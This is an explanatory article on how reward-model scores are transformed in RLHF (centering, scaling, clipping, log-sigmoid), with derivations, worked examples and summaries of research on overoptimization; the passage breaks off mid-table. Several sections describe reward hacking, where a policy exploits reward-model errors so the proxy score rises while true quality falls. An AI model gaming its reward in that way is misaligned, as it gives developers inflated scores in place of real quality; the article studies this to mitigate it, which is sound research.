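# Reward transformations in RLHF: centering, clipping and bounded rewards

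## How reward scores steer RLHF, and what rescaling them changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to give any response a single score in line with those comparisons. Further training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. A reward transformation changes the score before the training step uses it. For example, developers may subtract a reference level, or flatten the top of the scale so that a very high score counts for little more than a high one. Some transformations leave the end point of training unchanged, while others alter which responses the trained model produces.

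Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain the usual RLHF pipeline to statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on demonstrations written by people. This produces the starting policy, π0. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here it is a model that assigns a probability to every response y to a prompt x. Developers then collect comparisons, fit the reward model and train the policy against it. They ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct response to imitate.

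### From comparisons to scores

The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer swapped for one that returns a single number, r(x, y). To connect these numbers with annotators' votes, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the vote, while a response that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, by 2 an 88% chance, and by 4.6 a 99% chance. Fitting adjusts the network to make the recorded votes as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the winner of each pair and y_l is the loser. If the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, this is logistic regression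 on the difference between the two responses' features, as Liu and colleagues point out.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 1 and 3 imply an 88% preference for the second response, and so do scores of 101 and 103, or −4 and −2. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the number added to the scores can differ between prompts. For any function C, r(x, y) + C(x) fits every possible set of votes exactly as well as r(x, y). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves the same for rankings of more than two responses, where a factor exp(C(x)) appears in every numerator and denominator and cancels.

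So a score of 3 for a poem and a score of 1 for an answer about tax do not show that the poem is the better response. A fitted network gives each prompt an offset, but that offset comes from the network's initialization and how it generalizes, and the votes don't constrain it. Developers often set the offset by convention, for instance by shifting scores so that they average zero. The unit of the scale does have a meaning, because doubling scores of 1 and 3 for two responses to the same prompt would raise the predicted preference for the higher-scoring one from 88% to 98%, and that difference can be checked against the votes.

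### The objective and its solution

Training does not simply maximize the score. The standard objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

The first term is the average score of responses from the policy π. The KL divergence measures, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting policy's. The KL coefficient β (γ or τ in some papers) sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. One reason for the penalty is that the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives another reason, which would hold even for a flawless reward model. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response.

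This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, define

π\*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π0(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Put this into the objective, and it becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. Hence π\* is the one best policy. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as a Bayesian update, with the starting policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. For two responses with rewards r₁ and r₂, the update multiplies the odds of the first against the second under π0 by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

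Nobody can compute π\* for a real language model, because Z(x) sums over every possible text. Training algorithms approach it through samples.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and subtracts β · log(π/π0) from each score as a KL penalty. A second trainable network, the critic, predicts the expected reward, and a response's advantage is roughly the reward it earned minus that prediction. A positive advantage raises the response's probability at the next update, and a negative one lowers it. PPO clips the ratio of new to old probabilities to limit how far one batch can move the policy. The critic takes a lot of memory and compute because it is often as large as the policy, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative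 Techniques* (2025) points out that the critic is also hard to train, since typically only the last token of a response receives a reward.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores them, subtracts the group's mean from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. GRPO keeps the clipped ratio and normally makes the KL penalty a separate term in the loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO because the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the others in its group. Subtracting the group's mean also removes the arbitrary offset C(x) exactly, whereas PPO's critic has to track it.

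Transforming the score can therefore change the optimum π\*, the advantages that move the policy toward it, or both.

### Shifting, stretching and bending the scale

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The starting policy gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%. The reward model scores A at 1 and B at 3, and β is 1. The odds of B to A start at 1 to 4. The update multiplies them by e² ≈ 7.39, so B ends with 65% of the probability.

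**Adding a constant leaves the optimum unchanged.** Adding 10 to both scores makes them 11 and 13. Each exponential and Z(x) grow by the same factor, e¹⁰, so B still ends with 65%. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the same holds for adding any function of the prompt alone. The offset that the Bradley-Terry fit leaves undetermined is therefore harmless as long as the objective uses the score as it is. Centering alone subtracts the same number from the score of every response to a prompt, so it cannot change what an ideal optimizer would converge to.

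**Multiplying the reward by a is the same as dividing β by a.** Doubling the scores to 2 and 6 widens the gap to 4, which multiplies the odds of B by e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and raises its probability to 93%. Keeping the original scores and halving β gives (3 − 1)/0.5 = 4 and the same 93%. Halving the scores leaves B at 40%, just as β = 2 would. The general case follows from factoring a out of the objective: a·E[r] − β·KL equals a times (E[r] − (β/a)·KL). The reward scale and the KL coefficient are therefore not independent settings. At a fixed β, a transform that shrinks most score gaps will keep the policy closer to the reference model for that reason alone, so a fair comparison has to try several values of β for each transform or compare policies at equal KL divergence. When the multiplier differs between prompts, as it does when GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, the effect resembles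 using a different β for every prompt.

**A non-linear increasing transform keeps the order of the responses' boosts, π\*/π0, but changes how much probability each response gains.** For example, log σ(r) rises almost in step with r when r is well below zero and flattens out above zero. It turns the scores 1 and 3 into −0.313 and −0.049. B still scores higher, but by only 0.265, so its odds grow by a factor of 1.30 and its probability rises from 20% to 25%. That leaves B far behind A, whereas with the raw scores it overtook A.

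For this one pair, a larger β (about 7.6) would have had the same effect as the transform. But another pair might have the same 80–20 starting odds and scores of −4 and −2. The transform reduces the raw gap only from 2 to 1.89, and the higher-scoring response ends with 62%. Without the transform, no single β gives 25% for the upper pair and 62% for the lower one. A non-linear transform lets the developer decide how much a gain counts at different points on the scale, which no choice of β can do.

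The scores (1, 3) and (−4, −2) could come from two reward models scoring the same two responses. The models would differ by an offset of 5 and fit the annotators' votes equally well, so the votes can't determine the offset. With raw scores, B gets 65% in both cases. After log σ, B gets 25% with the first pair and 62% with the second. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about non-linear transforms in general. It proposes choosing a reference response to the same prompt and subtracting its score, r_ref, before applying the transform. Any C(x) appears in both scores and cancels. Centering doesn't change the optimum by itself, but it can when a non-linear transform follows it.

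### Overoptimization

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality people actually want. A policy can raise it by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of improving the response, which is called reward hacking. Overoptimization is the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls.

Measuring this with human judges takes a great many labels at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early RLHF system at OpenAI. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters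 on the rest. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, they recentered each model so that the starting policy's responses had an average score of zero.

The proxy score kept climbing as the KL divergence grew. The gold score climbed, levelled off and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold score R:

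- best-of-n: R = d(u − v·d)
- PPO: R = d(u − v·log d)

Here u and v are fitted constants (the paper calls them α and β, but that β is unrelated to the KL coefficient). The curve peaks at d = u/(2v) for best-of-n and at d = exp(u/v − 1) for PPO. Larger reward models had a smaller v and, under PPO, nearly the same u as small ones, so a larger reward model delays the decline. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then held up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimization than one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

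Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its coefficient β, the gold score at a given KL divergence did not improve. The penalty only made training settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping the run early. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds more widely, multiplying the reward by a constant cannot improve the trade-off between gold score and KL divergence either, because it is equivalent to changing β and only moves the point where training settles. A non-linear transform might change the curve itself.

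Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to responses unlike those on which they fitted the proxy. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher well after extra length stops helping. Random error in the proxy alone would not explain the decline. If the proxy equalled the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the gold score on average, though by less than the proxy score rises.

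The gold model in this experiment is itself a reward model from the same family as the proxies, and its labels had no noise. The experiment also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people really want. Later work has nonetheless found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO curve also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the height of the peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since going from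 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. However, they selected or reweighted samples from a fixed starting policy and left policy training to future work.

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat overoptimization as a general property of training against imperfect evaluators that recurs across RLHF, direct preference optimization and best-of-n sampling. They report that refitting the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, though each round helps less. They also report that reward models which reason before scoring do better on validation tests but often lose that lead once a policy trains against them. They call the decline a "structural guarantee", which seems too strong because the simple noise model above produces no decline, but a good deal of evidence supports expecting one in long training against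 a fixed reward model.

### Transforms in use

The table lists the main operations that researchers have applied to reward-model scores before the training step. The symbol c is a fixed limit, and the mean and standard deviation come from either a batch of scores or the scores for the group of responses to one prompt.

| Transform | Formula | Range | Reference level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering | r − r_ref, or r − mean | unbounded | score of a reference response, or an average |
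| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r_ref) | below 0, no lower bound | score of a reference response |
| Sigmoid | σ(r − r_ref) | 0 to 1 | score of a reference response |
| Clipping | r, cut off at −c and c | −c to c | the fixed limits |
| Whitening | (r − mean) / standard deviation | no fixed bound | mean of the batch or group |
| Calibrated reward | share of the starting policy's responses to x that y outscores | 0 to 1 | the starting policy's own responses |
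| Preference probability | P(y preferred to y′), for one or more rivals y′ | 0 to 1 | the rival responses |
| Sum of log-sigmoids | Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ − r_ref,ᵢ) | below 0, no lower bound | one reference score per reward model |

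## Why further gains in reward score may deserve less credit

Under the standard objective, raising a response's score from 4 to 5 counts as much as raising it from 0 to 1. Two arguments support giving the later point less credit. One is that a point of score may represent a smaller improvement once a response is already good. The other is that very high scores are more likely to be mistakes. The first argument would apply even to a reward model that predicted people's votes perfectly, whereas the second depends on what mistakes the model makes and where on the scale they fall.

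### What a point of score is worth

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores is the log of the odds that annotators prefer one response to the other. Against a reference response with a score of 0, a response that scores 1 would win 73% of comparisons, one that scores 4 would win 98.2% and one that scores 5 would win 99.3%. The first point adds 23 wins per hundred comparisons, and the fifth adds about one. Training on raw scores still multiplies the odds of generating a response by the same factor, e^(1/β), for each point. If developers mainly want people to prefer the response to the reference, the fifth point deserves about a twentieth as much credit as the first.

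The win rate may not be the right measure of value either. A log-odds score measures how consistently annotators agree, which can differ from how much better a response is. If two responses differ only in that one has a spelling mistake, nearly everyone will pick the other, so the score gap may reach 4 or 5 even though the reader gains very little. Two plans for treating an illness may split annotators evenly and get equal scores, even though the choice between them matters a great deal.

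Votes between two responses don't show how much better one is unless developers ask for that information. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic let crowdworkers mark how strongly they preferred a response. But they dropped the comparisons with the weakest marks and weighted the rest equally, so their reward model could not learn whether a preference was moderate or strong. They also converted scores into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, at about 174 Elo points per point of score. Just as a chess rating predicts how often one player beats another, a reward score predicts how often people will prefer one response to another, not how much the improvement is worth.

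A reasonable argument for the raw score starts from another derivation of the Bradley-Terry formula, in which each annotator perceives the quality of both responses with some random error and picks the one that seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution with the same spread for every response, score gaps are proportional to gaps in perceived quality, and every point is an equal improvement. The spelling example violates the equal-spread condition, since annotators make almost no errors there. The votes alone cannot show whether every point is an equal improvement, because they are compatible with any increasing relation between score and value.

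The value argument can also favor a convex transform, which grows steeper toward the top instead of flattening. A mathematical proof with one remaining gap, for example, may be worth little until somebody closes it. Diminishing credit makes most sense when developers want every response to be good enough and care less about making some outstanding. The log-sigmoid transform is one way to express that aim mathematically.

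### When errors make high scores suspect

The error argument starts from the winner's curse in auction theory. The bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins, and has probably overestimated it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies this to best-of-n sampling. The more candidates a developer draws, the more likely the top score is to overstate the quality of the response.

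This alone does not show that further gains deserve less credit. Let a response's score s be its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero and with variances v_q and v_e. The average quality of responses with score s is then

E[quality | s] = s · v_q / (v_q + v_e)

If the two variances are equal, responses that score 2 have an average quality of 1, and responses that score 8 have an average quality of 4. The reward model overrates the second group by 4 points on average, but each extra point of score still adds half a point of expected quality. Ordinary noise therefore justifies the same discount at every score. A larger β already applies that discount, so this kind of noise is no reason to transform the reward nonlinearly.

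The result changes when a few errors are much larger than the rest. Suppose that quality has a variance of 1 and that the error also has a variance of 1 in 99% of cases. In the other 1%, perhaps because the reward model misreads an unusual format, the error has a variance of 100. A high score now has two possible explanations. With an ordinary error, scores have a variance of 2, and a score of 8 lies 5.7 standard deviations from the mean. With a large error, the variance is 101, and a score of 8 lies less than one standard deviation out. Bayes' rule gives the probability p that a response with score s has a large error:

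p = 0.01 · N(s; 101) / (0.99 · N(s; 2) + 0.01 · N(s; 101))

N(s; v) is the normal density at s with mean zero and variance v. The expected quality is (1 − p) · s/2 + p · s/101.

| Score | Probability of a large error | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6.7% | 1.87 |
| 6 | 91% | 0.34 |
| 8 | 99.99% | 0.08 |

Expected quality peaks at 1.90 when the reward score is about 4.3, then drops steeply. Past a score of 7.5, it rises again by about 0.01 per point. Roughly one response in 220 from the starting policy scores above 4.3, so best-of-n with 500 candidates would usually return a response past the peak.

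The ideal reward in this example would rise and then fall as the score increases. The increasing transforms in use can at most level off. They must give a response that scores 8 at least as much reward as one that scores 2, even though the response that scores 8 has about one-twelfth the expected quality.

A ceiling on the score can help a lot. Suppose the developer sets it at 3 and makes β so small that the policy draws only responses that score at or above the ceiling, in the same proportions as the starting policy. The KL divergence is then 3.9 nats and the average quality is 1.45. At the same KL divergence, training on the raw score gives an average quality of only 0.30, but would have given 1.97 without the large errors. The ceiling therefore recovers about two thirds of the lost quality. It cannot remove the errors, however, and responses with large scoring errors increase from 1% of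 the starting policy's responses to 19% of the new policy's.

The ceiling also has to be well below the peak. When it is set at 4.3, three quarters of the responses above it have large errors, the policy moves further from the starting policy (5.4 nats), and its average quality drops to 0.69.

In this example, quality and error are independent, so the factor exp(s/β) splits into one part for quality and one for error. The average quality of the optimal policy for the raw score is 1/β, which rises as β falls. Most of the KL divergence comes from favoring large errors, so quality rises very slowly per nat. With heavier-tailed errors, even this slow improvement can disappear under a KL penalty.

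How much this matters depends on where a real reward model makes its mistakes. Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways true quality can change as selection on the proxy becomes stricter: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline steadily. An imperfect proxy could produce any of these. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) adds that large errors may lie among responses the starting policy already gives fairly often, so a policy can exploit them without moving far from where it started.

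### Measurements at high scores

Bai and colleagues first checked their reward models by grouping pairs of responses by score difference and comparing the model's accuracy in each group with the Bradley-Terry prediction. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched the prediction closely, and models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. So on responses like those in the training data, a score gap corresponded to the expected share of votes.

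Bai and colleagues then looked only at pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as they raised it. They give three explanations that the measurement can't separate, so the drop isn't clear evidence for the error argument. Good responses may be harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two responses that both score highly tend to have similar scores. The last of these would lower accuracy even in a perfectly calibrated model, because a small score gap means that annotators themselves are divided.

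Bai and colleagues' robustness test is more informative. They split the comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one model and scored its responses with the other. If the policy had really improved, both scores should rise together. They report "significant failures of robustness" as training pushed toward much higher scores, and they expected diminishing returns from further training once a policy's scores were high enough. The test probably understates the problem because both reward models learned from the same group of crowdworkers. Any mistake the crowdworkers consistently made would appear in both models and leave no gap between the scores.

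One of their examples illustrates such a mistake. A user asks how US presidential elections work. One response apologizes for not knowing, and the other gives a fluent explanation with wrong figures for the number of electors. The reward models strongly preferred the wrong explanation. Anthropic staff had written both responses, while the reward models were trained only on text from language models, so the pair was also unlike their training data.

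*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate a reward model's predictions remained during training. The experiments used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, under several reward transforms. At successive checkpoints, the paper compared the preference probability that the reward model gave to the policy's responses, σ(r − r_ref), with the policy's win rate against the starting policy. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, was the judge.

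The preference probability and the win rate agreed well at first. Once the preference probability passed about 0.8, the win rate fell abruptly for the transforms that let the probability rise further. Fu and colleagues also found that training on the raw score, the whitened score, a clipped score and a log-sigmoid transform all began to show reward hacking when the proxy score reached about 6. They conclude that the upper part of the reward scale is more vulnerable to hacking.

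The fall in the win rate resembles the mixed-error example more than the ordinary-noise example, in which quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. The fall also comes early, since a preference probability of 0.8 for a single response means a lead of only 1.4 points over the reference. At that lead, the sigmoid's slope is still 64% of its maximum, so even a sigmoid transform gives substantial credit for further gains.

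In this measurement, high preference probabilities occurred only after much training, when the policy's responses had also become less like the starting policy's, so the failure may come from the unfamiliar responses, with the high score as a symptom. The figure of 0.8 comes from small reward models that reached about 70% accuracy on test comparisons, and a better model might stay reliable for longer. The measurement also relies on DeepSeek-V3 as a substitute for human judges.

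*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often rubric scores agreed with the preferences of GPT-4.1, which served as the ground truth. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a language model checks one by one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. On pairs of responses from a weaker model, Qwen3-8B-Base, agreement was between 66% and 70%, depending on the version of the rubrics. On pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B it was between 40% and 49%.

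Zhang and colleagues counted every tie as wrong, and two good responses easily tie if both meet most of the criteria. The lower figures therefore don't mean that the rubrics did worse than a coin toss. These rubrics often failed to separate good responses, but the result isn't evidence that they gave high scores to bad ones.

### Better accuracy at the top instead

Zhang and colleagues respond differently to the weakness of high scores, arguing that developers should make the reward model better at telling excellent responses from great ones. Flattening the top of the scale discards that distinction. Two of Zhang's colleagues, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch, had earlier helped develop the log-sigmoid transform.

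Their argument starts from the formula for the optimal policy. Measure true quality as the share of the starting policy's responses that a response beats, so that it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Assume that the proxy score has the same even spread but may put responses in the wrong order. Let g(u) be the true quality of a response with proxy score u. The optimal policy's average quality, which is also its win rate against the starting policy, is

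∫ g(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)), with u running from 0 to 1

The KL divergence depends only on β, not on the order of the responses. The weight e^(u/β) concentrates probability on the responses with the highest proxy scores. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores receives 63% of the probability and the bottom half less than 1%. Once the policy has moved a moderate distance, training on a proxy that orders only its top tenth correctly can therefore work almost as well as training on a perfect one.

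We can also use the formula to compare the harm a ceiling does with its benefit. The table below gives win rates at a KL divergence of 2.3 nats. In the last column, a ceiling makes all scores in the top tenth equal, and the policy draws evenly from those responses.

| Order of responses under the proxy | Raw score | Ceiling over the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 96% | 95% |
| Best tenth in reverse order | 93% | 95% |
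| Best and worst tenths exchanged | 12% | 5% |

If the reward model only confuses excellent responses with great ones, a ceiling gains about two points when the top of the scale is in reverse order and loses about one when the order is right. The order matters more as KL divergence grows. At 3.6 nats, the raw score would give 99% with a correct order and 91% with a reversed top. If bad responses fill the top of the scale, neither the raw score nor the ceiling helps. A ceiling helps most when the top includes some bad responses but more good ones, as it did with the ceiling at 3 in the mixed-error example.

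Zhang and colleagues tested their proposal by refining rubrics. GPT-4.1 compared two strong responses to the same prompt and turned what distinguished them into new criteria. For a medical question, one new criterion was that the response should call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. On health questions, the win rate against Qwen3-8B was 21.7% with the initial rubrics and 34.4% after refinement on four pairs of strong and varied responses. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, while the refined rubrics delayed the decline.

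GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which could have favored the method. But scores on HealthBench, a benchmark whose criteria come from medical experts, also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35. The results support making high reward scores more accurate as a remedy for overoptimization. They are not evidence against flattening, since the experiment did not compare the two. A developer who has to use a fixed and unreliable reward model loses little by flattening its upper range, while one who has made the high scores accurate would waste some of that work.

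Reward scores need to be accurate over more than the very top of their range. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training. The most harmful error is scoring a bad response above the best one, which leads to reward hacking. A wrong score below the policy's initial average score usually does little damage, because training makes such responses less likely anyway. An error on a response that the starting policy almost never gives is also harmless for a time, but the longer training runs, the rarer the response must be for the error to stay harmless.

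Shang and colleagues used this classification to modify the usual accuracy measure, ignoring misrankings when the rejected response scored below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The modified measure was usually better than plain accuracy at predicting which reward models would lead to the largest improvement. But its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, so the distinction between harmful and harmless errors explains only part of how useful a reward model is.

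### What a flat reward costs

A transform that flattens high scores also shrinks the differences from which the policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can slow training even when the rewards put every response in the right order. When reward variance (the variance of the reward across the current policy's responses to the same prompt) is low, the objective is nearly flat around that policy and its gradient is small. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance.

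Under the sigmoid transform, a response half a point above the reference receives a reward of 0.62 and one half a point below receives 0.38, a gap of 0.24. Responses 4 and 5 points above the reference receive 0.982 and 0.993, a gap of 0.011. The gap in raw reward is 1 point in both cases, but the variance of the transformed rewards is about 470 times smaller for the second pair. If all gaps shrank as much as the gap in this example, the lower bound on training time would rise almost eightfold.

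Razin and colleagues tested this with the language model Pythia-2.8B, using a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by compressing the ground-truth scores while preserving their order. All six had the same overall scale after normalization. The compressed proxy ordered every pair of responses correctly, while the trained proxies ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs from the starting policy correctly. But the compressed proxy's reward variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the trained proxies.

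The policy learned much more slowly from the squeezed reward than from less accurate proxies. Some proxies beat the unsqueezed ground truth during the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts). After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the starting policy's responses. These correlations cover only six proxies, one of which Razin and colleagues built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the correlations may not be typical.

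Slow progress does not necessarily mean a worse result. When training against a proxy continued for long enough, the true reward levelled off before the proxy reward did and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models tended to reach a given true reward at a lower KL divergence. A developer can partly make up for low variance by multiplying the transformed reward by a constant, which multiplies the variance by the square of that constant. GRPO makes a similar correction automatically when it divides by each group's standard deviation. Neither step restores the relative gaps between rewards, so differences near the top stay small compared with those near the reference. A transform that is steep around the reference keeps most of the variance at the start of training and removes it later, when scores are high. This slows learning at that stage, which is desirable if high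 scores are unreliable.

Shang and colleagues identify another risk, that a policy may settle on mediocre responses. In the simplest version of their model, each response has its own parameter, and training pushes that parameter by the response's probability times its advantage. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.8, so the best response has an advantage of 1.8 and the mediocre one 1.6. The push is 0.018 for the best response and 0.16 for the mediocre one, because the mediocre one is more probable. The policy therefore concentrates on the mediocre response first and may take a very long time to shift away from it.

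Flattening the top of the scale brings the two rewards closer together and should make this worse. Shang and colleagues did not test such transforms, but they ran a similar experiment. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, giving it either half the reward for following only one or no reward unless it followed both. When one instruction was much easier, half credit could lead the model to learn only that one. A concave transform of the same scale would give more than half credit for following one instruction. In some cases, though, the model learned both instructions with half credit after failing to do so without it.

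### Discounting uncertain scores

Any fixed transform treats two responses to the same prompt alike if they have the same score. The error argument, strictly speaking, asks for a discount on scores that are likely to be wrong, and a high score is only an indirect sign of that. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a discount from the uncertainty itself. Instead of a single number, the reward model gives a probability distribution over the possible rewards for each response. An imaginary adversary may shift this distribution toward lower rewards but pays a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the new distribution and the original. The worst case that results is

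r_robust = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2β). With β = 1, two responses with a mean score of 6 and variances of 0.5 and 8 would get rewards of 5.75 and 2. A transform of the mean score would give both the same reward. The discount can also reverse the order of mean scores, which no increasing transform can do. For example, a response with a mean of 5 and a low variance would get a higher reward than the response with a mean of 6 and a variance of 8.

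The discount follows from choosing to guard against the worst case. The same paper shows that a Bayesian treatment without an adversary gives μ + σ²/(2β), which adds a bonus for uncertainty. If the aim is to maximize expected reward, only the mean matters. In the mixed-error example, that mean would already include the correction, since the expected quality at a score of 8 is only 0.08.

In practice, a reliable variance is hard to obtain. Developers often train an ensemble of reward models and measure how much their scores differ, but models trained on the same comparisons can share the same mistakes. If all of them overrate long answers, they will all give a high score to a long and useless response, and the variance will be close to zero. A ceiling on the score would still limit the credit for that response.

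## The log-sigmoid transform

The reward log σ(r − r_ref) rises almost one-for-one with the score r below the reference level r_ref and flattens above it. Many other curves have this shape, but *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang et al.) derives this one from a definition of what training should achieve, then tests it in RLHF.

### Derivation

Suppose that every response to a prompt is either good or not, and write G = 1 for good. Wang and colleagues want the trained model to produce the responses that the starting policy would give, on the condition that they are good. Bayes' rule gives this distribution, where ∝ means "proportional to":

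p(y | x, G = 1) ∝ π0(y|x) · p(G = 1 | x, y)

In principle, a developer could sample from it without any training. The developer would draw a response from the starting policy, ask someone whether it is good, keep it if the answer is yes, and otherwise draw again. To make the selection stricter or more lenient, Wang and colleagues raise the second factor to a power:

π_target(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · p(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/β)

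If 1/β is 3, for example, a response has to pass three independent judgements instead of one.

The next step uses the closed-form optimum of the standard objective. With a reward u(x, y), the best policy is proportional to π0(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/β). It equals the target if exp(u/β) = p(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/β), and taking logarithms gives

u(x, y) = log p(G = 1 | x, y)

What remains is to get the probability of being good from the reward model. This would be easy if annotators had labelled single responses as good or bad. A reward model fitted to those labels would return the log-odds of "good", so the probability would be σ(r) and the reward log σ(r). Comparisons don't provide this, because they leave the offset of each prompt's scores undetermined. Wang and colleagues therefore call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry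 model gives the probability of that preference as σ(r − r_ref), which leads to

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

The derivation explains why the transform raised B's share only slightly in the earlier example with two responses. The starting policy gave A 80% and B 20%, the scores were 1 and 3, and β was 1. With a reference score of 0, people would prefer A to the reference 73% of the time and B 95% of the time, so most draws of either response pass the test. Out of 100 draws, about 58 of A and 19 of B pass, which raises B's share from 20% to 25%, compared with 65% under the raw score.

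The log-sigmoid transform defines "good" probabilistically, so a response slightly below the reference still has nearly an even chance of counting as good. Under a stricter definition, where "good" means that the score exceeds r_ref, p(G = 1 | x, y) would be either 0 or 1, and the target would be the starting policy with every response below the reference removed. Korbak and colleagues describe such a filter for a dialogue system that must never curse.

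The derivation assumes that the reward model's probabilities are correct. If the reward model wrongly gives a bad response a lead of 6 points, the formula treats that response as almost certainly good. The derivation therefore supports the argument that an extra point matters less when the score is already high, and any protection against reward hacking is a side effect of the curve's shape.

### What the transform does to score gaps

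The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), where z is the response's reward minus the reference reward. A small increase in z therefore raises the transformed reward in proportion to the probability that the response would lose to the reference.

| Lead over the reference, z | Chance of beating the reference | Transformed reward | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.25% | −6.002 | 0.9975 |
| −2 | 12% | −2.127 | 0.88 |
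| 0 | 50% | −0.693 | 0.50 |
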